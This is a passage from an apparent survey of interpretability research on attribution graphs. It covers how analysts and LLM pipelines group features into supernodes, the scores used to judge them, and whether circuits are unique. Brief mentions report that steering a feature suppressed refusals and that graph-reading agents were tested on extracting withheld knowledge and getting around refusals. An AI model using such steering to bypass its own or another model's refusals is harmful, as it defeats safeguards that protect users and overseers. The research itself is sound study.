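In three of the four tasks, random features removed the original answer more often than the labeled ones did. A large enough disturbance anywhere in the network can remove it, and these swaps suppress and strongly amplify dozens of features at once. Producing a particular new answer is much harder, because the added features must carry information about that answer.

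In experiments on when chat models refuse requests, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered a random feature as a control, and refusals almost vanished for both safe and unsafe prompts. A researcher who had tested only that feature might have labeled it a refusal feature.

The supernode experiments by Ameisen and colleagues change fewer features and also track how other groups respond, so these rates don't directly apply to them.

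## Automatic grouping by a language model that reads feature descriptions

Patel and colleagues have a language model describe every feature in the graph, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. They wanted the simplest method that would still give some insight into a model, and they treat its output as a source of hypotheses to test later. ADAG and probe prompting work in the opposite order, measuring what a unit does before naming it.

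### Three passes over a list

GPT-5 mini writes the descriptions from excerpts and logit effects, as explained earlier. Each one has a short label and a few words of detail. For example, "say capital city" comes with a note that the feature fires on prepositions and articles before locations. The same model then groups the features in three passes:

1. Propose. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named supernodes, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
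2. Assign. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50 and puts each feature into an existing supernode or none. It may create a new supernode, but the instructions say this should be rare.
3. Refine. It reviews the result, merging supernodes that mean the same thing, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

In every pass, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. The method does not use the graph's edges or the features' layers and token positions, so it has no basis for treating the same feature differently at two positions. The human analyst of the Dallas graph did make such a distinction.

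Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and annotating one with about 585 features costs about $0.60. At those prices, annotating the first 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would cost between $350 and $4,200.

### Scores against human groups

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's supernodes with human ones using 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated for a demonstration of the circuit-tracer library. A language model wrote a new description of each supernode, human or automatic, by summarizing the descriptions of its member features. The comparison therefore depends on which features were grouped together, not on the names people gave their groups.

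A judge model then completed two tests. In feature detection, it received the supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one that belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it received ten excerpts and had to pick the five that came from the supernode's features. The wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Groups made by | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Features per group |
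|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 11.6 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The jump from 81.9% to 93.4% in feature detection probably comes from the wrong options. When the pipeline reads only the top 200 features, the ungrouped features include hundreds it never read, some of which would fit its groups well. If it reads the whole graph, it has already rejected every feature left ungrouped.

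A rough calculation supports this explanation. The average group has about 15 fewer members in the top-200 run than in the full run, and those 15 are among the roughly 500 ungrouped features that can serve as wrong options. About a quarter of the questions would then include at least one "wrong" option that fits the group. If the judge picked at random among the options that fit, the score would fall from 93.4% to about 82%, almost exactly the top-200 run's score.

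The human groups have the same disadvantage, because the analysts left most of each graph ungrouped. The top-50 and top-100 runs are therefore a fairer comparison, and their groups are also closest in size to the human ones. Against these runs, the gap is 14 to 17 points instead of 27.

Most of the remaining gap could come from how the test works. The pipeline groups features with similar descriptions, and feature detection checks whether a member's description resembles a summary of the others. A person who groups features by their role in the graph will do worse on this test even if the groups are right.

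The annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues published for "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") has a group like this, a "basketball" supernode with four nodes on "Jordan" and two on the final "al", from layers 1 to 21. It combines features that recognise the player with late features that are active just before the model writes "baloncesto". The group makes sense as a single step from the name to the sport, though its members' descriptions could differ a good deal. It is also arguably too loose, because it may hide the difference between "basketball" and "say basketball", which the pipeline's instructions require preserving.

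Text detection is less circular because the judge reads actual excerpts, and the automated groups lose their advantage on this test. The human groups scored 81.8%, and the pipeline's groups scored between 81.7% and 84.2%, depending on how many features it read. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% against 70.9% for the full pipeline. The scores are evidence that the automated groups are about as coherent as human ones, which is a good result at a cost of sixty cents, but only weak evidence that they are better.

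Patel and colleagues also show eight of the graphs next to their human versions, and the pipeline often makes finer distinctions. On one of two prompts about the season after spring, it has a "say summer" group where the human version has a general group for seasons and times of year. On the French version of the Jordan prompt, it adds a "say football" group that competes with the right answer. Patel and colleagues also credit the pipeline with separating Spanish-language features from those about the sport on the "Hecho" prompt, but this advantage is doubtful because the graph published by Hanna and colleagues has its own "Spanish / non-English text" group with 13 nodes.

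### The state between the city and its capital

Patel and colleagues separately tested the pipeline on 100 prompts of the same form as the Dallas prompt, which is not among the 15. For half of them, the answer is the capital of the US state that contains a given city or landmark, and for the other half it is the capital of the country that contains one. The pipeline produced a supernode for the unstated state or country, such as "Texas" for Dallas, on 97 prompts. In two of the three failures, the graph contained suitable features that the pipeline hadn't grouped. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

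Grouping features by their descriptions is a clear improvement on ADAG, which put Dallas and Texas in one group. The descriptions "Dallas (city)" and "Texas (state)" are easy to tell apart, even when the two features depend on the same word and affect the answer in the same way.

A language model that reads the prompt could presumably name the state without looking at any features. To prevent this, the instructions require supernode names to come from the members' descriptions and not from the prompt. The steering results are more reassuring. Setting the members of these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that Gemma had been getting wrong. The doubling result is more informative because suppressing arbitrary features can also remove a right answer, as Birardi and Paulo's random sets showed, but it would be surprising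 if amplifying arbitrary features supplied one.

The experiment shows that the "Texas" features affect the answer, but it doesn't test the arrows, so it doesn't show that "Dallas" acts through those features. The pipeline also has no information about edges.

### Transcoder features and raw neurons

Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline again on the same 100 prompts, using Gemma's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They collected new excerpts to match those available for the features. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they had GPT-5 mini describe its positive and negative behavior separately.

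The pipeline grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" supernode among the features but none among the neurons. The researchers suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept.

That is likely, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. The neuron graphs had about 148 units each and the feature graphs only about 45, and units further down the ranking are less likely to be relevant. In the comparison with human groups, the pipeline grouped 68 of the top 150 transcoder features, or 45%. That comparison used different prompts, but it suggests that features are about twice as easy to group as neurons, rather than three times. Some of the remaining difference may come from describing units by their top excerpts. ADAG, which doesn't rely on excerpts, got usable groups from neurons in a larger model.

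### Coherent groups that explain nothing about addition

Addition is a useful test because Ameisen and colleagues had already worked out by hand how other models do it, with separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 problems with two- and three-digit numbers, and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes:

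| Kind of name | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign" | 1,228 | 65% |
| Writing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Other | 103 | 5% |

For 114+405, the supernodes have names like "digit tokens", and none refers to carrying, size or looking up a sum. Other groups on these problems include "year digits" and "digits and currency". Yet on 20 of the addition graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, "not whether it reveals meaningful structure". In an extreme case, a "plus sign" group does well on the test because its members obviously belong together, but anyone could have guessed from the prompt that the model represents the plus sign.

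Gemma may also do addition differently from the models studied earlier. It writes 519 one digit at a time, so the graph for 114+405 covers only the "5". The last digits of the two numbers don't affect that digit in this problem, so the graph might well lack a last-digit path. But the rough size of the sum matters a lot, and no supernode in the graph represents size. Nobody has annotated these graphs by hand, so it isn't certain that they contain suitable features.

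The information was more likely lost before the grouping began. Ameisen and colleagues needed operand plots to correct the labels they had based on excerpts, and GPT-5 mini had no such plots. If it describes a feature as "digits in years", no later pass can recover the fact that the feature responds to a 6 plus a 9. Patel and colleagues think the approach could still work if they refine the descriptions and the grouping. Better descriptions would probably have to come from activations on arithmetic problems, because rewording the grouping instructions can't recover information missing from the excerpts.

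### The analyst's preferences in writing

The instructions for the grouping passes run to several pages and include many of the judgements a human analyst would make when reading a graph. The stated goal is a cohesive graph that highlights the prompt's "main intent and meaning". Each supernode should seem connected to at least one other, and the last pass removes any that has no clear connection to the reasoning or the predicted output. When a word in the prompt has several senses, features for the irrelevant senses go into a single fallback group. On the Dallas prompt, for example, "capital (economics)" would become part of "capital (general)".

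Most of these rules make the diagram more readable, but they also bias it toward the explanation people expect. For example, the grouping model is not allowed to create groups for the format of the prompt, such as "fill-in-the-blank", because the rule treats format as separate from the reasoning. If the model being studied relied on the format to get its answer, a diagram made under this rule would omit that cause and show only the steps that seem sensible.

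The strictest rule bars groups based on grammatical or structural patterns. The first pass may not create them "under any circumstances", and the last pass dissolves any that remain. One listed example of a group that is never valid is "say 'is'". The rule does little harm on the Dallas prompt, though it would exclude one of the human analyst's five groups, "preposition followed by place name".

Three of the 15 reference prompts, however, test grammar, specifically whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject: "The keys on the cabinet", "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". To continue the first with "are", a model has to keep track of the plural "keys" and ignore the nearer singular "cabinet". Hanna and colleagues use this circuit as their opening example and show a feature that seems to fire at the end of plural subjects. The rules would forbid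 a "say 'are'" group and might also forbid a group for plural subjects. The graph could then have supernodes for keys and cabinets but none that explain why the model chose "are" over "is".

The rules contradict each other on this point. An instruction repeated in all three passes allows groups for sentence structure if "the prompt or output is about it", so the result depends on which instruction GPT-5 mini follows. The paper doesn't show its graphs for the three agreement prompts. Its gallery covers eight of the 15 prompts, all about sports, seasons, currencies or languages. It also leaves out an ambiguous sentence about a guitarist, two small sums and an acronym. The rules could affect the acronym too, because they forbid groups for word fragments, and Ameisen and colleagues explained acronyms with groups like "say D_".

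The detection scores wouldn't reveal this kind of loss because they cover only the groups that exist. A pipeline that discarded every feature involved in agreement could still get perfect scores for the "keys" and "cabinet" groups.

Written rules have a large advantage over a person's habits because other researchers can read them, change them and rerun the pipeline. Removing the grammar rule and regrouping all 15 graphs would cost about $9.

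### A thousand Wikipedia sentences

Automatic annotation makes it possible to search for interesting circuits without choosing the prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence for context. They kept a sentence only if Gemma's top prediction was the true next word, had a probability of at most 80%, and wasn't a function word or punctuation. After the pipeline annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 rated each one from 1 to 10 on five kinds of interest. The researchers reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs and presented two.

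One of the two is "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph has supernodes about rivers, although the prompt mentions no water, and Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues read this as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that roads often follow rivers and "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of one, so a model could use the idea of a river to arrive at "Fork" without having planned the word "River". Suppressing the river features just after "Fork" and checking whether "River" still appears would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no steering on this prompt.

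The other example is "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", where the most likely next word is "Animated". The graph has separate supernodes for several award categories, so the model seems to promote several continuations at once. This is plausible but not very surprising, since the prompt has several good continuations and the grouping rules explicitly protect groups that compete with the answer.

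GPT-5.4's instructions also influenced what the search could find. They illustrate interesting graphs with earlier discoveries, including the hidden "Texas" step, the parallel paths in addition and the planning of several candidate words. Each of the two presented graphs closely matches one of these examples. There are also categories for unexpected mechanisms and for anything else of interest, but with these examples GPT-5.4 will probably be best at finding similar graphs. It doesn't see the edges, so it has to use the supernodes' names and some feature descriptions to decide whether they form a chain of reasoning.

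Two graphs out of 1,000 is a low yield, but the annotations cost about $50 in total, at about $0.05 each, and a person had to review only ten graphs. The search didn't measure how many interesting graphs the judge missed. Reviewing ten randomly chosen rejected graphs would have given a rough estimate for little extra work.

### Two features for "green"

Patel and colleagues list the missing edges and positions among their pipeline's limitations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that shows why edges matter. When a Claude model is given the question "What is the color of grass?", two of its active features have similar excerpts about green and promote similar tokens. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second has no effect. The second feature feeds later features involved in writing color codes for web pages, and inhibiting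 it does change the answer when the question is about the code for green.

A pipeline that reads only descriptions would almost certainly put both features in one "green" supernode. The supernode would score well, and steering all of it would change the answer, so neither test would reveal that one of the features has no role on this prompt.

The researchers then collected ten sets of three to five lookalike features, with one feature in each set that changes the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one as

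normalized rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 when given excerpts and promoted tokens, which is roughly the evidence GPT-5 mini has in the pipeline. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the later features that each candidate feeds, ranked by the rescaled weights described earlier. The ten sets were deliberately hard, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, 0.446 is close enough to guessing to suggest that when features look alike, a stronger model won't help much unless it also gets better evidence.

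### Agents that explore the graph

Newer systems give the language model access to the graph itself. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a group of agents that answer plain-language questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant cues. The agents follow paths through the attribution graph over several steps and can steer features to test an idea.

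Tan and colleagues avoid the problem with coherence scores by testing whether the system can complete tasks. The tasks are to find irrelevant cues that a classifier relies on, extract knowledge that a model was trained to withhold, and get around a model's refusals. On all three, the agents did at least as well as specialized methods that don't use the graph. This shows that the agents get something useful from their tools, but success doesn't guarantee that they have understood the underlying circuit. For example, steering alone might be enough to get around a refusal.

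*Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) reduces the reading needed by choosing nodes experimentally. It edits a fact stored in the model, builds attribution graphs before and after the edit, and selects the features whose role changed. In the edits it examines, those features seem to represent the edited knowledge. The software can also merge nodes into supernodes using rules based on those of Birardi and Paulo, but the paper doesn't evaluate this merging.

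Other agents explain circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, where a known right answer is easier to obtain. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, writes code to test the proposal by intervention, and tries again if the test fails. The best of four language models assigned the right one of five roles to 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Written explanations were harder, and the best model averaged 0.59 out of 1.

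The agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses but tested them poorly, with incomplete plans or code that didn't run. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code executions succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a case study on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components. It helped that people had already isolated this small circuit, but the agent still recovered parts of an arithmetic mechanism, perhaps because it could run experiments instead of relying on excerpts.

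That circuit had also already been published, and Khan and colleagues warn that an agent may remember a published explanation instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) argues more generally that agreement with published human analyses is an unreliable test, although the paper's own system looked competitive by that standard. The paper proposes scoring explanations by how similarly components function, which requires no human analysis for comparison. Any agent that reads the Dallas graph may also be relying on memory, since the path through Texas is by now the best-known circuit in the field.

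## How much of a circuit depends on the analyst

For most published circuits, an analyst could have drawn a different diagram from the same graph. Readers differ in how many boxes they draw, what they put in each and what they name them, and researchers have measured the effects of only some of these choices. The central claim can depend much less on the analyst than the diagram does. People and automated pipelines have analyzed the Dallas prompt in at least three models, and all of them found something that represents Texas, although their results otherwise have little in common.

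### Nine choices

The table lists an analyst's main choices, roughly in the order they come up.

| Choice | Has anyone measured its effect on the conclusion? |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Partly. The unstated state or country turned up on 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. |
| Target token | Apparently not. |
| Pruning level | Only its effect on the graph's size and scores. |
| Nodes shown | Partly. Reading more nodes makes groups larger but adds few new ones. |
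| Feature labels | Mainly their accuracy. In addition, correcting one label revealed an extra step. |
| Group boundaries | Partly, through steering and entity swaps. |
| Group names | Hardly at all. |
| Steering settings | Yes, and the effect can be large. |
| Cases published | No. |

The choice of prompt matters because each graph covers only one prompt. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues call graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

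The number of groups is easy to change. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on whole graphs instead of the top 50 features, it grouped nearly eight times as many features, but the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. Skipping the final clean-up pass raised it to 11.1, while the feature-detection score fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%. The score is therefore little help in deciding how many groups a diagram should have.

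The values an analyst gives neurons in a steering experiment can reverse its conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that affect how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answers two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result carried over to new questions. Giving the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions barely changed the preference. Their activations are nearly constant across questions, so there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. From the zeroing result alone, many researchers would conclude that these neurons help the model recall the capital.

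Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect of all these choices on an attribution graph. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did something similar for an older kind of circuit, made up of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and just under half produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread.

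Two randomly chosen combinations of analysis choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behavior is in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The choice of evaluation metric had the largest effect, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the metric was fixed.

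These figures probably overstate the problem for attribution graphs, because different metrics measure somewhat different things and the method for computing an attribution graph has fewer such settings to choose. Still, 27% is a lot of disagreement about something as coarse as early, middle or late, and it arose before any human reader had added labels.

### Six readings of the Dallas prompt

The Dallas prompt is the best place to compare readers because so many people have used it.

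| Reading | Model and units | Size | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by hand | Haiku, CLT features | not compared | separate group |
| Public annotated graph, by hand | Gemma-2 2B, per-layer features | 19 nodes in 5 groups | separate group |
| Patel and colleagues, from descriptions | Gemma-2 2B, per-layer features | 42 features before grouping | separate group |
| Birardi and Paulo, from probe prompts | Gemma-2 2B, CLT features | 458 features in 8 groups | "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" |
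| Earlier circuit work, by hand | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 8 groups | separate group |
| *ADAG*, from attribution profiles | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 25 groups tested | merged with Dallas |

The groups around Texas vary much more. The public annotated graph has a group for prepositions followed by place names. Patel and colleagues' pipeline would not allow that group, but may instead add one for neighboring Southern states. The probe-prompt reading has separate boxes for "Dallas" and "Austin", and the attribution-profile reading has a box that suppresses southern capitals. Even a single reading can be inconsistent. The text of Birardi and Paulo's paper lists "state" among the eight groups, but the caption of their diagram lists "(capital) related" instead.

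Some of this variation comes from the methods and models rather than the readers. The difference between 19 nodes and 458 features mostly reflects the transcoder, the pruning threshold and how much of the graph each method tried to group. Haiku and Gemma are also different models, so a box may appear in only one of them because the models work differently. The type of unit matters too. For a prompt about Wilmington, Delaware, Patel and colleagues used the same pipeline on Gemma's transcoder features and its neurons, but found groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey only among the features.

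Two comparisons come closer to isolating the analyst's effect. The public annotation and the pipeline by Patel and colleagues use the same model and type of transcoder, with somewhat different pruning, and both have a Texas group. On Llama's neurons, people separated Dallas from Texas, while *ADAG* merged them. This difference in interpretation affects the most important step in the circuit. However, *ADAG* built its groups from many capital questions at once, so they weren't meant to give the best diagram for this one.

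In the swap experiments by Birardi and Paulo, 38 of 49 states responded to the human groups and 40 to the automated groups, but the results differed for at least six states. Missouri and North Dakota responded only to the human groups, so at least four other states must have responded only to the automated ones. Similar totals therefore don't mean that the groups captured the same thing.

### The case that analysts construct circuits

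The skeptical argument has three premises:

1. Many groupings fit the same graph.
2. The analyst chooses among them with a claim already in mind.
3. Readers see only the grouping that the analyst chose.

If all three hold, a neat circuit is partly the analyst's construction, and its neatness is weak evidence about the model.

Many groupings fit the same graph. There are about 5.8 trillion ways to sort the 19 grouped nodes of the public Dallas graph into groups. Nearly all of them make no sense, but even if only a tiny fraction are sensible, the analyst still has plenty of choice. For example, an analyst could split the Texas group into early and late layers, or merge the two groups that fire on "is".

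Ameisen and colleagues also say openly that they group features by whatever facet matters for "the claim we are making about the mechanism". A grouping chosen this way can still be accurate, even though it leaves out other facets of the features. But the same freedom would let an analyst find support for a false claim.

Anthropic published interactive graphs alongside its diagrams, so outsiders can inspect many nodes that the analysts left out of the diagrams. But Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure whether their supernodes were coherent and left readers to judge that. Few readers will spend an hour or two regrouping a graph to check, and those who try will start from the analyst's labels.

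The edge weights don't depend on the labels, which is a strong defense of the method's results for individual nodes. It is a weaker defense of the arrows in a published diagram, because these depend on how the analyst groups the nodes, and positive and negative edges can cancel within a group.

Interventions give better evidence for a grouping because they can fail. If the analyst had merely invented the Texas group, adding California features would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". But a successful intervention doesn't show that the group has the right boundaries. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires a model to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Copying activations from the simpler question (who is the main character?) into 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba",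 in 28 of 32 cases across three small models.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. Two analysts could therefore publish groups that don't overlap, each with a successful experiment. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The analysts would probably give both groups the same name, so the result casts more doubt on which neurons belong in the group than on the claim about the step.

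The last reply is that nobody should treat these graphs as final. Lindsey and colleagues describe them in their review as "circuit hypotheses" for interventions to test, and Patel and colleagues take the same view. The analyst's part in constructing a circuit is then no objection, since people construct every hypothesis. This reply works as long as readers keep treating the diagram as a hypothesis. But a diagram with five labeled boxes is much easier to remember than the qualifications around it, and Anthropic's summary for general readers had already left out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

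The skeptical argument seems right about the details of most diagrams, but it is much weaker against a claim that has led to a specific and surprising prediction, such as "Sacramento".

### Would two analysts agree?

No published study seems to have had several people independently group the nodes of the same attribution graph. This is surprising, since other fields that rely on human labeling routinely check whether annotators agree.

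The closest work covers single features. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged machine-written interpretations of 40 SAE features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They agreed on whether an interpretation was plausible for 92.5% of the features. On a finer question, which relation label to give, they agreed for only 70%. The usual way to correct such figures for lucky matches is Cohen's kappa:

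κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.826 for the plausibility decision and 0.576 for the relation labels. The second value implies that about 29% agreement would be expected by chance. So experienced people agree well on whether a given interpretation is plausible, but noticeably less on how to classify it. Grouping the nodes of a graph should be harder still, because the analyst has no candidate answer or fixed list of categories.

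In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, three human annotators and GPT-5-mini predicted whether features would fire on given texts. The model matched the human predictions 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a correlation of only 0.74. The match rate is not corrected for chance, so it may overstate their agreement.

Studies with hidden or shuffled labels are rare too. The blind case studies by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tested the interpretation of single features, not the grouping of many. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels, their swaps failed, which shows that software needs the right labels to choose which features to steer. It doesn't show whether a person would notice that the labels were wrong or would build an equally convincing story from them.

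A direct study would be fairly simple. Ten experienced readers could each annotate the same 20 graphs, with the model, transcoder and pruning threshold fixed. On some graphs, they would see the evidence for each feature but not the words of the prompt or the answer. On others, the experimenters would shuffle the labels without telling them. At one to two hours per graph, the reading would take 200 to 400 hours in total.

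The natural measure for the groups is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of nodes. Let P₁ and P₂ be the number of pairs that each reader puts in the same group, M the number that both put together, and T the number of all possible pairs. Then

E = P₁ × P₂ / T

ARI = (M − E) / [(P₁ + P₂)/2 − E]

where E is the value of M expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Birardi and Paulo used this index to compare their rule-based roles with automatic clusters of the same measurements. With four clusters, the score was about 0.51 overall and 0.35 on the state-capital prompts. Even two programs that work from identical data can differ a good deal.

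The index has a serious weakness here because it counts every pair equally. If one reader merges the public Dallas graph's "Texas" group with its "capital cities / say a capital city" group and otherwise agrees with the original analyst, the index is 0.65, even though the separate Texas step is gone. The index is only 0.57 for a reader who keeps the Texas group intact but leaves every other node on its own.

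The study should therefore also ask each reader a few fixed questions, such as "Is there a separate step for the state?" and "Is there a path that skips it?" Kappa on the answers would measure whether readers reach the same conclusion, which matters more than whether they draw the same boxes. A high score with the correct labels and a low one with shuffled labels would be good evidence that readers are following the graph, but it would be alarming if they told similar stories with both sets of labels.

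### Is there one right circuit?

Even perfect agreement between analysts wouldn't show that their circuit is the only one that fits. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data, together with the model's assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations are identifiable in this sense. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behavior in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

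Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three units each, the network was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that a language model, which handles many tasks, has fewer possible explanations.

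In larger models, more than one circuit can still perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 for the same two-name task that Mahale used. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they share only 96. Each solves the task perfectly with every other connection set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that researchers should stop calling any of them *the* mechanism.

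The paper's own results suggest that the two circuits are less independent than their small overlap implies. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, showing that a circuit can do the task alone doesn't establish how the whole model does it.

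Better experiments can sometimes show which circuit is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one with only B. The two are the same size, so choosing the smaller one doesn't help. But if X is 1 and the experimenter forces A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, while the A-only circuit outputs 0. A similar test rules out the B-only circuit, and the circuit with both nodes passes both tests. In the Dallas circuit, the Texas path and the shortcut might likewise each be able to produce "Austin", so it would be useful to intervene on each path separately.

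Different explanations don't always conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, and that changing the level produces another valid interpretation. For example, a diagram with one Texas box is compatible with one that splits the box in two.

Attribution graphs avoid part of the identifiability problem because the software calculates the edges among all the active features instead of searching for a small circuit that happens to work. For a given model, prompt and transcoder, there is only one possible set of edges. The ambiguity comes back when someone trains a different transcoder or starts to group the nodes. Méloux and colleagues also note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behavior. For example, any grouping that lets a researcher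 redirect "Austin" to "Sacramento" is good enough for that purpose, but this success isn't enough to show whether the model reasons in two steps.

### A survival test

Mahale proposes a rule for explanations that companies file with regulators. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and files a claim only if a large enough share of the results agree. A simpler version could work for attribution graphs: a claim belongs to the graph to the extent that it survives reasonable changes of grouping, labels and pruning threshold. In practice, an analyst would

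1. write the claim in one sentence, along with what would contradict it;
2. regroup the graph with another person or method, relabel the features without looking at the prompt, and try several thresholds;
3. sort the resulting readings into those that support the claim, contradict it or are silent on it;
4. repeat the exercise with shuffled labels, to see how often the claim appears by accident.

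The score is the fraction of all readings that support the claim. Readings that neither support nor contradict it need to be counted separately, because a coarse grouping can hide a step without being evidence against it. Comparing the score with one from shuffled labels guards against vague claims. For example, almost any regrouping would support "Something about places affects the answer", but shuffled labels probably would too.

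The Texas step does well on this test. Five of the six readings in the table show it as a separate group. The sixth, *ADAG*, merges Texas with Dallas, so it neither supports nor contradicts the step. Relabeling matters little here, since a feature for Texas law or Texas cities still represents Texas. The step appears in a graph pruned to 42 features and in one with 1,182. However, these readings are not a fair sample, because everyone involved already knew the famous answer. The 97 successes on 100 similar prompts are some reassurance, though the people who ran that test also knew what they were looking for.

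The stronger claim that "Austin" depends *mainly* on the Texas step has much less support. Measuring how much of the answer comes directly from Dallas, bypassing Texas, would require an intervention that holds the Texas features fixed. Grouping the features into different supernodes can't provide that measurement.

A weaker claim in the account of addition is that Haiku finds the last digit of 36+59 by looking up the pair 6 and 9, as if in a table. Steering the relevant features negatively spread the answer over a range of about five, so they do affect it. But an analyst using the original label, "the sum ends in 5", would miss the lookup step, and Ameisen and colleagues recovered it only because they had operand plots. Grouping features by the numbers they respond to, regardless of their role, would also hide it. Ameisen and colleagues do not report testing whether the step still appears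 at other pruning thresholds.

The transcoder is a further reason for doubt. Lindsey and colleagues warn in their review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations that resemble trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show lookup features instead. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these features result from the architecture that the model and the CLT share. A CLT feature can't pick out a sum in one step, so a CLT would probably need something like lookup features even if the model's computation were easier to describe differently.

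The broader claim, that Haiku handles the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately, looks safer because suppressing either path left the other mostly intact. The most detailed part of the explanation, that Haiku added 9 to itself, is the least secure. It would account for the final 8 in Haiku's wrong answer of 98 when the researchers suppressed the 6, but the same reasoning predicted the wrong last digit when they suppressed the 9 instead.

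### Making a reading checkable

A reader can't run the survival test without knowing what the analyst did. Most of the necessary information already exists by the time an analyst publishes a diagram, so reporting it would take little extra work:

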